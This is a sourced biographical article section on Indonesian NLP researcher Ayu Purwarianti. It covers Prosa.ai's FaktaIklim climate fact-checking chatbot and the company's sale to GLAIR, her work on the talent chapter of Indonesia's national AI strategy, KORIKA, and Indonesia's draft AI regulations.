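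Purwarianti described the aim in terms of language: "Our goal was to build a system that truly reflects Indonesia's diversity." The three regional languages are the same as those in her NusaDialogue dataset, which Prosa also worked on with FAIR Forward.

The company released some climate data and models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Prosa Text* lists about 57,000 entries for stance detection (working out whether a text is for or against something) and about 26,000 for translation. These very likely come from the same project. A stance detector could separate a post that spreads the volcano myth from one that debunks it.

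FaktaIklim's AI gave users an immediate assessment, marked as preliminary. Prosa's team then reviewed flagged cases before updating the platform. The labels "misleading" and "unverifiable" improve on a simple test for fakes, since many claims are exaggerated or impossible to check. For instance, a post can draw the wrong conclusion from a real volcanic eruption.

The arrangement also avoided the main problem of 2019, because the final say had moved from a ministry to a private company. The company had a planning ministry as its partner and government agencies among its sources. Climate science is easier to fact-check than election rumours because there is a large body of published research to check against. Even so, Afgiansyah, a communication lecturer at Universitas Mercu Buana, wanted the project to gather new source data and involve more verifiers and other stakeholders.

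It is hard to say how well either chatbot worked, because Prosa and its partners do not appear to have published accuracy figures or user numbers for either. The secretary general of a society of environmental journalists tested FaktaIklim at a workshop in March 2025 and expected it to be a reliable tool for reporters, but the comment comes from a BMZ Digital article promoting the project. The climate models on Hugging Face had three to six downloads each in a listing that seems to date from spring 2025. Those numbers reflect interest among developers, since people could use the chatbot without downloading anything.

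Sources differ on who funded FaktaIklim. The Sociable reports that the Indonesian government paid for it, mainly through its weather and climate agency. FAIR Forward's *Replication part (4)* (2026), the programme's catalogue of datasets and models, names the German development ministry as the funder. The catalogue is probably right, because it comes from one of the organizations that ran the project.

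### Sale and closure

In May 2026, at a closing ceremony for FAIR Forward's work in Indonesia, Purwarianti told Karlina Octaviany, an AI adviser at GIZ, that a larger company had bought Prosa and that it would shut down. The ceremony was probably the Jakarta event that GIZ's *Indonesia–Germany Sets a Milestone in Inclusive AI* dates to 6 May.

The buyer was GLAIR (GDP Labs AI Research), which The Sociable describes as a subsidiary of the Indonesian conglomerate Djarum Group. Purwarianti said everything Prosa owned now belonged to GLAIR. Some staff stayed and others found jobs elsewhere. The price and exact date of the sale are not public.

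The Jakarta Post's *Singaporean researchers to help create Indonesian language based AI* (December 2023) called GLAIR a portfolio company of GDP Venture, Prosa's lead investor. Before the sale, GLAIR and Prosa had also worked on an Indonesian large language model with Datasaur, another GDP Venture portfolio company. The sale therefore looks more like an investor combining two of its businesses than a takeover by an outsider, although nobody involved has described it that way.

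Purwarianti said that Indonesian AI startups struggle because foreign companies such as Google offer broader packages and Indonesian customers show little enthusiasm for local products. She added that the government treats startups like any other company, which is hard on those without enough capital. She had a stake in the business, so her account is not neutral, but it fits what is known of Prosa's finances. The company was still losing money in late 2021, when it was already competing with Google and at least four Indonesian firms. General-purpose language models probably made things worse, because they can do much of the text analysis that had brought in most of Prosa's revenue.

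By August 2026, The Sociable was describing her as Prosa's former NLP lead and a lecturer at ITB. There is no sign that she took a post at GLAIR.

The closure leaves FaktaIklim in doubt, because its website used a Prosa address and Prosa's own team did the reviewing. FAIR Forward's catalogue still listed the project in July 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone was still checking claims.

NusaDialogue is safer, because the data are public and no longer depend on Prosa's servers. The Sociable counted only 56 downloads from Hugging Face, though the true total may be higher because the site normally displays downloads for the past month. Purwarianti had hoped the dataset would prompt researchers elsewhere in Indonesia to start collecting data in their own regions. "But, as it turns out, we have not quite accomplished that," she said.

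## Work on Indonesia's national AI policy

In 2020 Purwarianti helped write Stranas KA, Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045. She worked on the part about talent, which covers everyone from schoolchildren to researchers and startup founders. By August 2025 she was deputy chair of KORIKA, a body that grew out of the strategy.

### Who wrote the strategy

BPPT, the government technology agency, set up five working groups with experts from government, universities, industry and AI communities. Its *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020) lists 80 people in these groups. The forewords date from July 2020, and the agency's press printed the document that December.

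| Working group | Chair | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and policy | Ismunandar, research ministry | 19 |
| AI talent | Mirna Adriani, Universitas Indonesia | 18 |
| Infrastructure and data | Michael Purwoadi, BPPT | 16 |
| Research and industrial innovation | Indra Utoyo, the state bank BRI | 14 |
| Priorities and quick wins | Yono Reksoprodjo, the defence university | 13 |

Purwarianti is second on the talent group's list, after Adriani, whose question-answering systems she had competed with in the 2000s. Of the group's 18 members, at least eight came from universities, four worked for companies, and others came from BPPT, the financial regulator and the president's staff office.

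The groups' names match the main chapters, so Purwarianti's group presumably wrote chapter 4, on talent. She was not in the ethics group, so she should not get credit for chapter 3. Even within chapter 4, it is impossible to tell which ideas were hers. Nine editors and 19 reviewers also worked on the strategy, and the reviewers included the research minister.

### How she came to policy work

BPPT does not explain how it chose the members, and none of Purwarianti's published biographies seems to either. That leaves only the order of events. She had worked on engineering accreditation since 2015 and had run ITB's doctoral programme in her field since 2016. Prosa.ai built the anti-hoax chatbot with the communications ministry in April 2019, and she became head of the ITB AI Center that August, less than a year before the strategy was finished.

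Any of these could have brought her to BPPT's attention. Her years of running degree programmes are most relevant to a group on talent, and the AI Center made her an obvious person to ask at ITB. BPPT also asked her colleague Dwi Hendratmo Widyantoro, who was in the same group, and two other people with ITB affiliations, who were in other groups.

The lists make it less likely that she was there to represent her company, Prosa.ai. Her entry gives only ITB as her affiliation, and Prosa.ai does not appear in any of the five groups, whereas Kata.ai, an Indonesian chatbot company, had people in four. She probably wasn't representing the computational linguistics association she had chaired until 2018 either, because the ethics group had a member listed for "IACL", which is very likely that association.

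Still, she co-owned an AI startup while helping to write a chapter that recommended support for AI startups. This was not unusual in a process that invited companies to take part openly, but her entry in the list does not show that she co-owned the company.

### The talent chapter

The chapter starts from the problem that Indonesia had too few people with AI skills, and that those people often lacked the skills companies wanted. The government's 2020–2024 development plan already included a national talent programme, but the group considered the programme too general and wanted a separate one for AI.

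The group divided AI talent into workers, who develop products, researchers, who invent new ones, and entrepreneurs, who start new industries. It then proposed four sets of programmes and suggested an agency to lead each activity. These are some of them:

| Programme | Activity | Suggested lead |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Map of AI occupations; national competence standards | Communications ministry and certification bodies |
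| Talent management | Database of AI workers, researchers and entrepreneurs | Education ministry |
| Talent management | AI talent strategy, including scholarships | President's staff office and the planning ministry |
| Learning | Teaching materials and training data for learners | Education ministry |
| Innovation | Incentives for AI researchers and teachers | Research ministry |

The chapter covers certification in the most detail. To take an invented example that follows the chapter's steps, suppose a bank wants to hire someone to build a customer-service chatbot. The occupation map would define the job and place it on Indonesia's nine-level qualifications scale. A competence standard would list what the person must be able to do, such as preparing training data or measuring a model's accuracy. The applicant could learn these skills at a university or in a training course. In either case,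 a licensed body would test the applicant and issue a certificate, so the bank would know that the applicant met the standard.

This resembles the accreditation work Purwarianti already knew, in which assessors compare a degree course with a published standard. She may have argued for it in the group, but others could just as easily have done so.

The plan is hard to keep current in a field that changes this fast. ChatGPT came out about two years after BPPT printed the strategy, so a standard written in 2020 would not have covered it. The group did call for regular updates to certification. It also wanted certificates that industry recognizes, which matters even more, because a certificate does little for a graduate if employers ignore it.

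Some of the proposals have little to do with technical skill. The group wanted schools to teach computational thinking (roughly, breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out) together with character education. It also wanted to build national character and nationalism into the AI certification scheme, though the chapter does not explain how nationalism would be tested. The group named the agency that promotes Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology, as a possible lead for this work.

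#### A company to start the cycle

The most ambitious proposal in the chapter is for a new organization that would get AI development going. It would work like this:

1. Government and industry found the organization together, because management and money have to come first.
2. Indonesians with experience in multinational companies run it, and a national selection picks its staff of 100.
3. The staff study the market, do product research and create new products, which bring in revenue.
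4. The organization supports universities with data, money and equipment, and the universities train more workers, researchers and entrepreneurs.
5. The universities gradually take over the research, while the organization keeps only a management role. Some of the entrepreneurs found startups, and the cycle continues.

The whole plan depends on step 3, because if the products don't sell, there is no revenue to pass on to the universities. Prosa.ai is a discouraging comparison. It had research-trained founders, an established investor and working products, but was still losing money more than three years after it started. A state-backed organization could survive losses for longer, but it would then depend on public money, when the group intended it to support itself from the market.

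#### Targets and results

The strategy's introduction cites a study in which the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, examined six countries' AI strategies. One weakness the foundation found was vague goals, which make success hard to measure. Indonesia's strategy was supposed to avoid this with measurable targets.

Most of the talent programmes fall short of that. For example, the group wanted more people with certificates but did not give a number or a deadline. The staff of 100 is a rare exception. A roadmap in the final chapter divides the strategy's programmes into two periods, 2020–2024 and 2025–2045, but the second is too long to put much pressure on anyone.

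The chapter's wording also does not oblige any ministry to act. For most activities, it names an agency that "can" do the work, with several others in support, and BPPT describes the whole strategy as a reference for ministries, local governments and others.

It is unclear how many of the programmes the ministries carried out, but a few hints from 2026 are not encouraging. In October, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026), the government was still "laying the groundwork" for a national AI ecosystem, including the development of talent. The group had also wanted a study of what helps AI startups grow. That study may have taken place, but if so, it doesn't seem to have helped Purwarianti, who complained in May 2026 about the government's treatment of startups.

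Universities have made some progress on their own. ITB now requires all its students to take a course in data and AI literacy, the kind of teaching proposed in the chapter, though there is no evidence that the strategy led to this.

### KORIKA

The strategy also proposed a body called KORI-KA to coordinate the four sectors that wrote it. BPPT presents KORI-KA in the chapter on industrial research and again in a closing section on institutions, which reuses the talent chapter's diagram of how universities, companies and government would work together. The talent group's ideas were therefore part of the case for KORI-KA.

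The coordinating body from the strategy appears to exist now as KORIKA. Its entry in the alumni business directory of RMIT, an Australian university, gives its English name as the Collaborative AI Research and Industrial Innovation Association. Since KORIKA is an association, it does not appear to be the product-making company with a staff of 100 from the talent chapter.

Purwarianti's slides from August 2025 are the source for her post as deputy chair, but they don't give her appointment date or duties. She could have joined at any time between the strategy's release and the talk, and her role could range from daily management to a purely nominal title. Her earlier work on the strategy makes her a natural choice for the post, but the only evidence that it led to her appointment is that it came first.

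### Training for policymakers

Purwarianti also took part in a course on AI ethics for Indonesian policymakers. FAIR Forward, the German development programme that later worked with Prosa.ai on FaktaIklim, ran it with local partners Harapura Impact and AptaWorks. BMZ Digital.Global's *The future is thinking along* describes a three-month course for 23 policymakers that opened in Bandung, continued partly online and ended at a centre for disability inclusion in Bali.

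The participants studied AI ethics, how to write AI policy, and how AI rules differ between sectors. They also worked through cases of policies governments had put into practice. Rama Devi Lanka, a policymaker from the Indian state of Telangana, told them about AI frameworks there. After the course they joined a network of AI policymakers from Africa and Asia meant to give them continuing support.

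The article does not give the year. March 2024 is probably the latest possible date, because the article calls Purwarianti head of the ITB AI Center, a post she left in 2024, and uses the communications ministry's old name.

Her own role is just as unclear. The article credits her with a "crucial role" in shaping Indonesian technology and shows her with other speakers, but it does not say whether she taught, designed the course or only spoke at an event. She described the training as something "we" were doing, which suggests more than a guest appearance, but this is weak evidence, especially in an article that promotes the programme.

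She told the participants that Indonesians had for too long talked about AI mainly in terms of efficiency and innovation. She said technology "is not an end in itself" but a way to improve people's lives. Of the other speakers, Andreas Bondan Satriadi wanted people with disabilities to be able to take part in and benefit from AI, and Kautsarina Adam of the communications ministry focused on privacy and data security.

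### Her public views on AI

Purwarianti states her views most fully in the August 2025 slides, which she prepared for a talk at the LSPR Institute, a communication school in Jakarta. She begins with the values and errors that a model picks up from its training data. A developer cannot fix this completely by improving the algorithm, because the problem predates training.

Her answer is "human-centred AI", whose purpose is to improve human well-being. Purwarianti lists these requirements for it:

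- It should be transparent, explainable and accountable.
- It should be fair and inclusive.
- It should be safe and secure.
- Humans should control it.

These are close to the six principles she had proposed to ITB's professors in May 2023. Safety, fairness and accountability are in both lists. Transparency and inclusion are new, and competence is gone. The change may only reflect the audience, since professors have more say than the general public over whether the people who run AI systems are competent.

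Most AI ethics guidelines contain similar principles, and few people would object to any of them. It is harder to decide what to do when a system can't meet them all. Explainability is the clearest example. Developers can describe in general how a language model produces text, but they often can't explain why it gave a particular person a particular answer. Her list would rule out many uses of the models she was explaining if read strictly, but would allow nearly anything if read loosely. She doesn't indicate in the slides which reading she prefers.

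Human control is easier to put into practice. FaktaIklim's staff, for example, had the final say on verdicts, but reviewed them only after users had seen them. This takes fewer resources than reviewing verdicts beforehand, but it is a weaker form of control because a wrong verdict could already have misled someone.

The slides end with a plan for talking to the public about AI, meant to build trust, awareness and active participation. Purwarianti wants people to hear that AI is a tool that serves humans and makes work easier, and also that it has risks and limits. These messages conflict somewhat, because people who learn how often a model can be wrong may trust it less. Lower trust isn't necessarily a failure, since a student who checks a chatbot's answer before copying it has understood her point better than one who simply trusts it.

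### The draft presidential regulations

Indonesia is now preparing two presidential regulations that would have more legal force than the 2020 strategy, Stranas KA. One contains a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029, and the other covers AI ethics. Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that by late June 2026 the communications ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which handles the president's legal documents. The drafts set out broad principles and aim to attract investment in talent and infrastructure, two of the main subjects of Stranas KA.

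Reuters saw a draft of the roadmap that month. Widianto (2026) reports in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* that the draft sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI, "especially in the president's priority programs". One of these is a $15 billion free meals scheme, which would use AI to design menus for different regions. According to Perwitasari (2026) in *Indonesia Plans to Embed AI in Key Programmes*, the draft forecasts that AI could raise Indonesia's GDP by 12%, or $366 billion, by 2030. These figures imply an economy of about $3 trillion, around twice its recent size, so the forecast looks very optimistic.

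The roadmap covers five years, far fewer than the 25 covered by Stranas KA. Nezar Patria, the deputy communications minister, explained the five-year period in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), arguing that AI is developing so fast that a ten-year policy might be too slow to change. Patria did not mention Stranas KA, but the argument applies to it even more strongly, because the 2020 groups wrote it before generative AI became widely available and its second phase runs for two decades.

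The shorter plan, however, has been delayed. The rules seemed close to launch in June, but the government was still preparing them in mid-July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), and Antara News described both as unfinished at the end of October. If the president signs the roadmap in 2027, at least a quarter of its four-year period will already have passed.

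In the meantime, the government relies on older laws, mainly the electronic information and transactions law and the 2022 personal data protection law. Patria wants to study the technology thoroughly before regulating it, so that the rules are not too burdensome. He also warned that an AI agent authorized to act for a bank could cause serious losses by making a mistake, which is a reason not to wait too long.

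*В Индонезии формируют национальную модель управления ИИ* (2026), a November article from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, describes draft Indonesian rules that sort AI systems by risk and set special requirements for the most sensitive uses. A bank's automated lending system would probably face more checks than a program that suggests recipes, though the details could still change.

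Parliament may also pass an AI law. On 17 November 2026 one of its commissions asked for an AI bill to be added to the 2027 legislative programme. The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, complained that Indonesia still had no specific AI rules and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, as Putra (2026) reported in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. Bob Hasan, who heads the body that draws up the programme, was open to the idea if the commission had an academic paper supporting the bill. Otherwise, the bill would have to go on the medium-term list. The commission was also still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills, so a law in 2027 looks unlikely.

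There is no direct evidence that Purwarianti had any part in the two draft regulations, though the ministry could have consulted her through KORIKA or ITB. Antara News quotes only Patria and does not list who drafted the regulations, so the absence of her name is very weak evidence that she was not involved.
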